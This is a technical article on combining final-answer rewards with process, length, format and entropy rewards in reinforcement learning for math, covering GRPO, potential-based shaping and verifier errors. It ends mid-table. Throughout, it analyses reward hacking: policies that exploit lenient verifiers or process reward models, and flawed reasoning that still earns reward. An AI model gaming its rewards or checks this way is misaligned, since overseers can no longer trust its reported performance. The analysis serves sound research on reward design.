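# Combining final-answer rewards with process, length, format and entropy rewards in reinforcement learning for mathematics

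## How reinforcement learning on math problems works and where extra rewards enter

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behavior more likely. It has become a standard way to improve the mathematical reasoning of language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Mathematics suits the method because many problems have a single answer. A short program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, so developers can train on thousands of problems without paying anyone to grade the steps.

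Many developers also reward the way the model gets to its answer. They may reward correct steps, brevity, a fixed layout, keeping to one language, or being more or less certain in the choice of words. These extra rewards sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it. Where they enter the training loop helps explain why.

### One problem through one training step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a school algebra problem as an illustration. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14.

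Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a problem. A training step begins with the policy generating several complete responses to the same problem. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. Suppose a group has four rollouts, and two of them reach 14. In the third, the policy does not double the 7 when it clears the fraction, and answers 7. In the fourth, it finds 14 but then calculates the denominator and answers 35.

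A program called the verifier then extracts the final answer from each rollout, usually from a box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with 14. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. This score is called the outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), used fixed rules of this kind wherever a problem allowed them, because a model cannot easily manipulate such a check. The details of the rules still matter. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models with a lenient verifier that accepted the last number in a response when it found no box. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict verifier that rewarded only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy.

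The four rewards are now 1, 1, 0 and 0. A widely used way to turn them into a training signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group. With G rollouts and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. This calculation divides by G inside the standard deviation, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) do in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. Code that divides by G − 1 instead gives ±0.87, which slightly changes the size of the update but not its direction.

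For each token in each rollout, the algorithm computes a small change to the model's parameters that would make that token more likely, then multiplies the change by the rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and those in the other two less likely. The updated policy then generates new rollouts for the next batch of problems.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a larger advantage. If only one of the four rollouts had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. When all the rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no update. This happens often. For example, a policy that solves a problem nine times in ten will get every rollout in a group of eight right about 43% of the time, and the computing time spent on those groups is wasted. Some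 recipes, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), train only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts.

GRPO takes its update rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy by removing the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio, for instance 20% up or down. PPO usually also needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy. The penalty's weight varies widely: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in DeepSeek's later R1 work, and zero in *Reasoning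 Curriculum*, which drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this loop to train a model named R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. During this training, the model had no human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What the outcome reward leaves out

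The outcome reward is sparse. It gives one bit per rollout, right or wrong, even though a rollout could run to 65,536 tokens late in R1-Zero's training. On problems that the policy never solves, the reward provides nothing that training can use.

It also gives every token in a rollout the same credit. The fourth rollout above set up and solved the equation correctly but then answered the wrong question, so all of its tokens get −1, including those in the line that says the numerator is 14. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a solution with one slip at the end is penalized for its good steps as well as its bad one. These errors in credit partly average out over many rollouts, since the same sound steps also appear in solutions that succeed, but generating those rollouts takes most of the compute.

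The verifier also doesn't measure how readable a response is or how much compute it takes. A correct answer gets the same reward after 200 tokens as after 20,000. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training and were hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in the target language, even though it slightly reduced performance.

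A shaping term is any reward that designers add to the outcome reward to influence how the model reasons or writes. Five kinds account for most of the experiments.

| Shaping term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Step correctness (process reward) | Whether each step of the written reasoning is valid, or brings the right answer closer |
| Length | The number of tokens, usually with a charge for long responses |
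| Format | Whether the response follows a required layout, such as separate tags around the reasoning and the answer |
| Language | The share of words in the target language |
| Entropy | The policy's uncertainty about the next token, usually averaged over a response; some designs reward it and others penalize it |

The entropy term predates this kind of language-model training. Schulman and colleagues included an optional entropy bonus in PPO to keep the policy trying different actions before it settles on a few.

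In the simplest design the shaping term joins the outcome reward before GRPO computes any advantages:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \, R_{\text{shaping}}$$

The weight λ sets how much the extra reward counts. R1-Zero used two terms, correctness and format, with equal weight. Other designs combine several small terms. For example, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a recipe for grade-school problems in which a correct answer earns 2.0 and five further terms for tags, structure and non-empty sections total 1.7. A wrong answer with perfect formatting can therefore earn nearly half of the maximum reward.

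Small extra rewards can also change the ranking among correct answers. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) compares two responses with the right answer. One has all the required tags and more than four calculation steps, and scores 7.5. The other has neither and scores 4.1. If those two made up the whole group, GRPO would assign the second an advantage of −1, and the update would make a correct solution less likely because it lacked the tags and steps.

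### From marking answers to marking steps

The choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps predates GRPO. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) made the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned by imitating human-written solutions, which the paper counted as process-based training. Another was given a few worked examples in its prompt and then learned only from final answers, through expert iteration. In this simpler form of reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly samples many solutions and trains on those with the right answer.

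The two versions had nearly the same final-answer error rate, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for the answer-only version, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for answer-only training. One of the flawed solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The answer-only figure would be 7.9% if both had to object to a solution and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

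Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a network that scores solutions, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Unexpectedly, its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). When they rewarded the policy using this model instead of the answers themselves, the share of faulty reasoning among solutions with correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, a reward model also picked the final solution from 96 samples. The researchers warned that these results may be specific to math, where a bad step seldom leads to a correct answer.

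A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores each reasoning step. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to predict the labels of humans, who had marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. When the PRM chose among many candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices were correct. It beat both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

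That experiment did not involve any reinforcement learning, although it is often cited as the case for rewarding steps. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so the result supports using PRMs to pick among finished solutions. Training a policy against the same scores is a much harder test, because over thousands of updates the policy has many chances to find solutions that the PRM rates too highly.

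Others did put step scores into the training loop. Human labels are expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of work that produces them automatically. Math-Shepherd, an early example, used such scores in PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* did the same in GRPO. In the GRPO version, a process reward model scores the end of every step, the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. Two tokens in the same rollout can then get different credit, which is impossible with the outcome reward alone. However, summing over steps also creates an incentive to change the number of steps.

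Step scores can also be computed without a trained model. A program can cut a rollout at several points, let the policy continue from each cut a few times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. A step earns credit if it raises the success rate and loses credit if it lowers it. This measures progress directly but uses many tokens. When Singh and colleagues used four continuations from each of five cuts, the continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. With the same total number of tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 50 updates this way, against 584 with the outcome reward alone, and finished 14.3 percentage points less accurate. At equal training time, it was still 7.8 points behind. For the same number of updates, the step reward led by 1.5 points, so the signal was useful in that setup, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Their rollouts were short,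 at most 380 tokens in this comparison, and the trade-off might differ for longer solutions.

DeepSeek-AI did not use trained reward models to score either answers or steps in R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. It had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a policy raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Retraining the reward models to prevent this would also have taken more resources and complicated the training process.

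### The benchmarks

Five problem sets recur in this research. GSM8K, which Uesato and colleagues used, contains grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, including 1,319 in its test set. MATH contains high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and many papers test on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME problems come from the harder invitational exam that follows them. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems.

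The strongest AI systems of 2026 have gone far beyond all five tests. Most experiments on shaping terms use models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their scores are useful for comparing training methods but not for judging what AI can do in mathematics. Some of the tests are also very small. The two AIME papers set each year have 30 questions in total, so one question is worth more than three percentage points, and a gain of that size on AIME alone is weak evidence that a reward helps.

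## What it means for two rewards to conflict, and when shaping is provably harmless

An extra reward can lower accuracy in several ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others. People use the word "conflict" for at least four situations.

| Conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A wrong answer gets a higher total reward than a right one | Points for layout outweigh the points for correctness |
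| Strategy | A less accurate way of working has the higher average reward | Short responses are right less often but avoid a charge for length |
| Timing | The policy learns the easier reward first, and accuracy drops meanwhile | Responses shrink before the policy can reason briefly |
| Measurement | The shaping term mismeasures what it should measure | A process reward model gives a faulty step a high score |

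### Keeping every right answer above every wrong one

Simple arithmetic rules out a ranking conflict. Suppose the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the shaping term S always lies between S_min and S_max. With weight λ, the lowest possible total for a right answer is 1 + λS_min, and the highest possible total for a wrong one is λS_max. Every right answer therefore outranks every wrong one if

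$$\lambda \,(S_{\max} - S_{\min}) < 1$$

For every right answer to outscore every wrong one, the shaping term's weight times its range must be smaller than the reward for correctness. The grade-school recipe, with 2.0 points for correctness and up to 1.7 for tags and structure, meets this condition if none of the extras can go negative, because the worst right answer scores 2.0 and the best wrong one 1.7. If correctness and format each score 0 or 1 and have equal weight, the condition fails, because a right answer without the tags ties with a wrong answer that has them.

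Some shaping terms have no fixed range. If a right answer earns 1 and each good step adds 0.1, a wrong answer with eleven good steps scores 1.1, more than a right answer with none. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) found that some wrong answers in an existing collection of step-labeled solutions had the highest total for their question. Length penalties have the same problem. With a penalty of 1 point per 10,000 tokens, a right answer of 20,000 tokens scores −1, while a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens scores −0.5.

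A correct ranking also doesn't stop GRPO from reinforcing wrong answers. When all the rollouts in a group are wrong, the ones with the best layout score above the group's mean, so they get a positive advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed rollout should never get a positive advantage. The inequality above can't ensure this, because it compares right answers with wrong ones and such a group has no right answers.

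### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A policy chooses how to work on a problem, and that choice sets only the probability that its answer is right. Suppose long reasoning solves a problem 60% of the time and carries a length penalty of 0.30, while short reasoning solves it 40% of the time with a penalty of 0.05.

| Rule for the penalty | Average for long reasoning | Average for short reasoning | Winner |
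|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.40 | Long |
| Every response pays it | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 | Short |
| Only right answers pay it | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | Long |
| Only right answers pay it, and the long penalty rises to 0.50 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | Short |

In the second row, the ranking is correct because a right answer scores at least 0.70 and a wrong one at most −0.05. Training would still favor short reasoning, because longer reasoning adds 0.25 to the penalty but only 0.20 to accuracy.

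The third row applies gating, which means paying a shaping term only when the final answer is correct. Long reasoning now escapes the penalty on the 40% of attempts that fail, and it comes out ahead. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies its extra reward by correctness for a related purpose, to make correctness the primary objective. But gating only moves the point at which the winner changes. If p is the chance of success and c the penalty, long reasoning wins under gating when

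$$p_{\text{long}}(1 - c_{\text{long}}) > p_{\text{short}}(1 - c_{\text{short}})$$

With the other numbers fixed, this holds until the long penalty reaches about 0.37. Without gating, the limit is 0.25.

If the policy could produce any response at will, the ranking condition would be enough, since the response with the highest total reward would always be correct. The strategy conflict exists because the policy sometimes fails and the more reliable approach incurs a larger penalty. The conflict should therefore be small on problems the policy solves almost every time with either approach, but it can be large on problems where success depends on long reasoning.

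Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied the general case. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the average totals under two reward functions, they call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot can clean three rooms that all matter equally, but its owner rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it does half as much good. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, cleaning one set of rooms never earns more than cleaning another set that does more good.

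The robot in this example makes fixed choices, but language models sample their responses at random, and the result for such policies is much more restrictive. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. With the numbers above, a policy that always gives a right, long answer averages 0.70, while one that always answers briefly and is right 80% of the time averages 0.80 × 0.95 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.75. Whenever two right answers have different totals, a policy can gain more by switching to the higher-scoring kind than it loses through a few extra errors.

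*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive, and would count a case as reward hacking only when the true reward falls below some threshold. The objection is fair in practice, because training may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. The theorem is still useful to designers because it shows that no weight, however small, makes a brevity or format reward completely safe, so they have to measure how much a given weight reduces accuracy.

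### When the easier reward comes first

A policy can lose accuracy during training even if the policy with the highest total reward is accurate. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts and uses the required tags half the time. A group of eight rollouts will contain a right answer only about 8% of the time, so few updates on this problem will reinforce correct answers. More than 99% of groups will mix tagged and untagged responses, so nearly every update will reinforce the tags.

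*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyzed a reward with three levels: highest for a right answer, lower for a wrong answer in the right format, and lowest for everything else. This reward ranks responses correctly, but the paper predicts that the policy will tend to exploit it on problems where the format is easy and the answer is hard. The policy can also learn to shorten its responses first, with accuracy dipping as they shrink. Whether the dip matters depends on whether accuracy recovers, so stopping a comparison early can make a temporary conflict between the rewards look like a permanent loss of accuracy.

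### Trade-offs and measurement errors

The 60% and 40% example involves no mistake in scoring. A program can count tokens exactly, and someone who pays for each token may well prefer the short strategy. The trade-off would remain even with perfect measurement, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers.

Measurement errors are different because they reward behavior nobody wants. If a process reward model scores a bad step as good, the policy earns more reward by writing similar steps, and neither accuracy nor reasoning improves. Lowering the weight limits the harm, but only better measurement removes the cause. Whether a shaping term has this problem can depend on its purpose. The number of tokens measures inference cost exactly, but it is a poor measure of needless text because it counts a useful check the same as a repetition of equal length.

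Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a scoring error makes reward rise while correctness falls. They studied verifiers that accept some wrong responses, but the bookkeeping is the same for any pass-or-fail score. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are actually wrong. The average reward is p, and the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls at any moment when

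$$p\,\dot{q} > (1 - q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. For example, if the acceptance rate p rises from 50% to 60% while the error rate among accepted responses q rises from 10% to 30%, reward rises by ten percentage points but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

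The push toward such errors also tends to grow as they become more common, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. Moya and colleagues also proved that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal the problem, since the prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted response were right. Finding the errors takes separate information, such as audits of whether some accepted responses are correct. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. A rising reward curve is therefore no evidence against a measurement conflict. The theory assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a right answer and training in infinitely small steps, but this practical conclusion doesn't depend much on those assumptions.

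### The bicycle that rode in circles

One family of shaping terms cannot create a ranking or strategy conflict. It prevents failures like the one Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

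*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal at the end of the row earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With no time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

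Subtracting 3 points for each move away fixes this. The agent then loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before any shaping. In effect, each position has a height, and the shaping reward for a move is the change in height. Because height depends only on position, the changes add up to zero over any route that returns to its start.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in a state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a later reward counts, with γ = 1 meaning no discount. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to every move:

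$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, adding this extra reward does not change which policies are best, for any choice of Φ. A reward of this form is called potential-based shaping.

The core of the proof is a telescoping sum, in which neighboring terms cancel. For an episode that passes through the states s₀ to s_T, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

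The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so its actions cannot change this number. Every policy's average total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

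The same argument works from any point in the middle of an episode. If Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that state, the best action does not change. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The original and shaped rewards put all policies in the same order, so the pair is one of the few that are not hackable in the sense used by Skalse and colleagues.

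*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that in episodes of finite length, all final states must have potential zero. Suppose a designer training a model on mathematics problems uses a process reward model's score as Φ and forgets to set it to zero for finished responses. The sum of the shaping rewards then includes the finished response's score, so a wrong answer that the process reward model rates highly keeps its bonus.

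Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal. Other shaping terms can be harmless on particular problems, but their form alone does not guarantee it. Bonuses for each step are a common example of terms without this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes or a delayed ending. A language model cannot return to an earlier state, because each new token makes the text longer, but it can keep adding steps to earn more bonuses.

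### Potential-based shaping for a language model

When a language model solves a problem, the state is the problem together with everything written so far, and an action adds a token or a step. Training on final answers normally uses no discount. The total reward for a response y to a problem x is then

$$R_{\text{total}}(x, y) = R_{\text{outcome}}(x, y) - \Phi(x)$$

where Φ(x) is the potential of the problem before the model has written anything.

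A natural choice for Φ is the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from the current point. Take the rollout from the first section that found the numerator, 14, but then answered with the denominator, 35. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 once the model has written the numerator. The steps up to that line earn 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The wrong final step earns no outcome reward, and the potential drops from 0.9 to its final value of zero, so that step earns −0.9 and the rollout totals −0.5. If the rollout had answered 14 instead, the last step would have earned 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, for a total of +0.5. Both totals equal the outcome reward minus the starting potential of 0.5.

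With one reward per response, potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO. All rollouts in a group answer the same problem, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(x) from each reward. This shifts the group mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages are identical to those from the outcome reward alone. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only if the algorithm gives different credit to different steps, which ordinary GRPO does not do.

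Steps can receive different credit even when the total is zero. Singh and colleagues give a minimal example, a response of two tokens with potentials 0, 1 and 0. The first token gets +1 and the second gets −1. A method with one reward per response would make no change, because the credits sum to zero, but an update that credits each token separately makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

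Whether the guarantee holds depends on how the algorithm assigns this credit. If it credits each step with all the reward that follows, a step taken from state s gets the outcome reward minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the text before the step, subtracting it in the basic form of the update can change only the noise in the estimate, not its average direction, whatever Φ is. An algorithm can instead credit each step with its own difference alone, as in the +0.4 and −0.9 above. This identifies the bad step more sharply, but the average direction is guaranteed to be right only if Φ accurately estimates the policy's chance of success. Many step rewards are used in this second way, so a telescoping total is not enough to show that they are harmless.

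*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains models to write computer-checked proofs, uses potential-based shaping as a guide for assigning credit to steps. Credit should be positive along valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterward. The paper claims no formal guarantee, because the true chance of success is unknown. Forbes and colleagues adapt two later relatives of potential-based shaping, GRM and ADOPS, to the scores of process reward models and compare them with a simpler method called Delta.

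### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it doesn't cover how fast or how reliably training finds them. In principle a good potential helps a lot, because if Φ were each state's value under the best policy, an agent could see the consequences of each action immediately. A bad potential can send early training in the wrong direction. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting from different initial values. In practice, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that shaping a humanoid robot's rewards sped up training only marginally, although training was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms than to the scale of ordinary ones.

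Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how far a finite training run can depart from the theory. They used the step credit described in the first section but centered and rescaled it, so the theorem does not strictly apply. After 32 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, runs with a small weight on this credit were within three points of training on outcomes alone, while runs with a large weight ended 12.4 points lower. In checkpoints from the large-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the part of the update from step credit still matched almost exactly the direction given by an independent estimate of progress. Response length barely changed, but the policy's entropy nearly tripled and it moved much further from its starting point than in the small-weight runs. They consider this consistent with optimizing the step reward too hard, although they did not isolate the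 cause.

Potential-based shaping also cannot express a preference that is supposed to change the best policy, such as a preference for brevity. Suppose a designer sets the potential to minus 0.0001 for each token written so far. Each token then lowers the reward by 0.0001, but the final move to potential zero adds the whole amount back. A response of 20,000 tokens ends up with the same total as one of 200. An incentive that makes the policy choose shorter answers has to change how the reward ranks answers, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do.

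Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, rewards partial progress by letting unfinished attempts keep the potential they have reached. The potential is 1 exactly when an attempt passes the verifier, so every passing attempt still outscores every failing one. This rules out a ranking conflict but still allows a strategy conflict. An agent that always reaches 0.9 without passing would average 0.9, while one that passes half the time and otherwise reaches 0.5 would average 0.75.

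## What a correct final answer does not show about the reasoning

Potential-based shaping preserves the outcome reward's ranking of policies, but that reward is the same for a valid solution and a lucky one if they end in the same answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) therefore uses separate variables for whether the verifier accepts the extracted answer and whether the reasoning is valid.

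### How training rewards lucky errors

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the gap with two probabilities. Let α be the chance that the policy reasons validly on a problem, and ε the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, the expected outcome reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \alpha + \varepsilon(1 - \alpha)$$

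Suppose 60% of rollouts are valid (α = 0.6) and a flawed rollout has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer (ε = 0.1). Of 100 rollouts, 60 are valid and right, 4 are flawed but right, and 36 are flawed and wrong. Accuracy is 64%, and one in 16 correct answers comes from flawed reasoning. GRPO gives all 64 correct rollouts the same advantage, +0.75, so the update reinforces a flawed rollout with the right answer as much as a valid one.

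This does not by itself mean that training makes reasoning worse. The same formula can be written as (1 − ε)α + ε, so if ε stays fixed, the reward can rise only when α rises. But if the policy can raise ε by finding flawed methods that reach the correct answer more often, reward can rise while quality falls, as with the verifier errors in the previous section. For example, if α drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and ε climbs from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

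### The counterfeit coin

Ye and colleagues give an example from their training data. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and is either too heavy or too light. The task is to find it in as few weighings as possible on a balance scale.

The model's solution begins by weighing the 1-gram and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on the left and 8 on the right, so seeing which side is heavier reveals almost nothing. The model still draws conclusions from it, and names the same two suspects whether the right side is heavier or the sides balance. After more steps and some code, it answers that the minimum is two weighings.

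The model's answer of two weighings is correct. A valid solution would be to weigh the 1-gram and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram coin, and then the 2-gram and 3-gram coins against the 5-gram coin. Genuine coins would balance both times. If only the first weighing is uneven, the 1-gram coin is fake, and if only the second is, the 5-gram coin is. If both are uneven, the 2-gram coin is fake when the side holding it is heavier both times or lighter both times, and otherwise the 3-gram coin is. One weighing cannot be enough, because it has only three possible results and there are four coins. The model's solution contains none of this reasoning, but its answer could easily be right by chance because it is a small whole number.

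To estimate how common such cases are, Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning and had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, check the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the correct responses. They had instructed it to count skipped steps as flaws, along with guesses, logical errors and arithmetic mistakes, so the figure includes incomplete arguments as well as invalid ones.

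A model judge is most useful when it points to a particular bad step, because a person can then check the claim, as with the first weighing above. Its approval is weaker evidence, since it may have missed an error. Ye and colleagues call the audit approximate and say it cannot replace careful human judgment, especially on subtle unsupported jumps. Neither a person nor a model can tell from the text of a solution alone whether the written steps produced the answer.

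### Right answers to olympiad problems

Human graders found a much larger gap on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 146 final-answer competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the graders accepted the reasoning in only 39.7% of the solutions.

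Their percentages let us calculate ε for each group of problems as the share of flawed solutions that still had the right answer.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 24 of 31 (77%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 | 13 of 31 (42%) |
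| OpenMathReasoning, a public training set | 56 | 52 | 30 | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 59 of 88 (67%) |

Ye and colleagues describe ε as a small probability, but here it is 0.67. At that value, raising the share of valid reasoning from 40% to 50% would add only about 0.03 to the expected reward. The IMO row shows an extreme case, in which the policy almost never reasons validly. Nearly all of its correct answers come from flawed solutions, so the outcome reward reinforces almost exclusively flawed solutions.

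Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the main errors and guesses 34.1%. The guesses included answers that a model inferred from a pattern in a few cases without proving them. This often works on olympiad problems, where finding the answer can be much easier than justifying it. That, along with the different judges and models, may explain much of the difference from Ye and colleagues' lower figure.

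Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to reward hacking caused by outcome rewards. They did not grade the same models before reinforcement learning, so their data don't establish that cause. The flaws could have come from earlier training, and outcome rewards might even have made them less common.

They also tested how well model judges matched the human labels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions a judge catches with the share of its objections that are right. Overall scores ranged from 52.9 for QwQ-32B to 83.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the OpenMathReasoning group, five of the seven models scored below the 63.4 that a judge would get by calling every solution flawed. The judges date from early 2025, and newer ones may be considerably better, but a model judge's count still needs checking against human labels before anyone relies on it.

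### The case that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers also improves the reasoning. If correct chains of reasoning lead to the right answer more often than incorrect chains do, then in a large group containing both, the correct chains' mean reward is above the group average and the incorrect chains' is below it. GRPO computes advantages by comparing each reward with the group average, so on average its update makes correct chains more likely.

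This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' formula. With α at 0.6 and ε at 0.1, valid rollouts have an advantage of +0.75, while flawed rollouts average −1.13 because most get the answer wrong. The condition holds whenever ε is below 1.

However, an average over all flawed reasoning can hide a flawed method that often reaches the correct answer. Suppose a policy uses three kinds of reasoning on a problem.

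| Kind of reasoning | Share of rollouts | How often it gives the right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 30% | 100% | +1.08 |
| Unjustified shortcut | 20% | 80% | +0.68 |
| Other errors | 50% | 0% | −0.92 |

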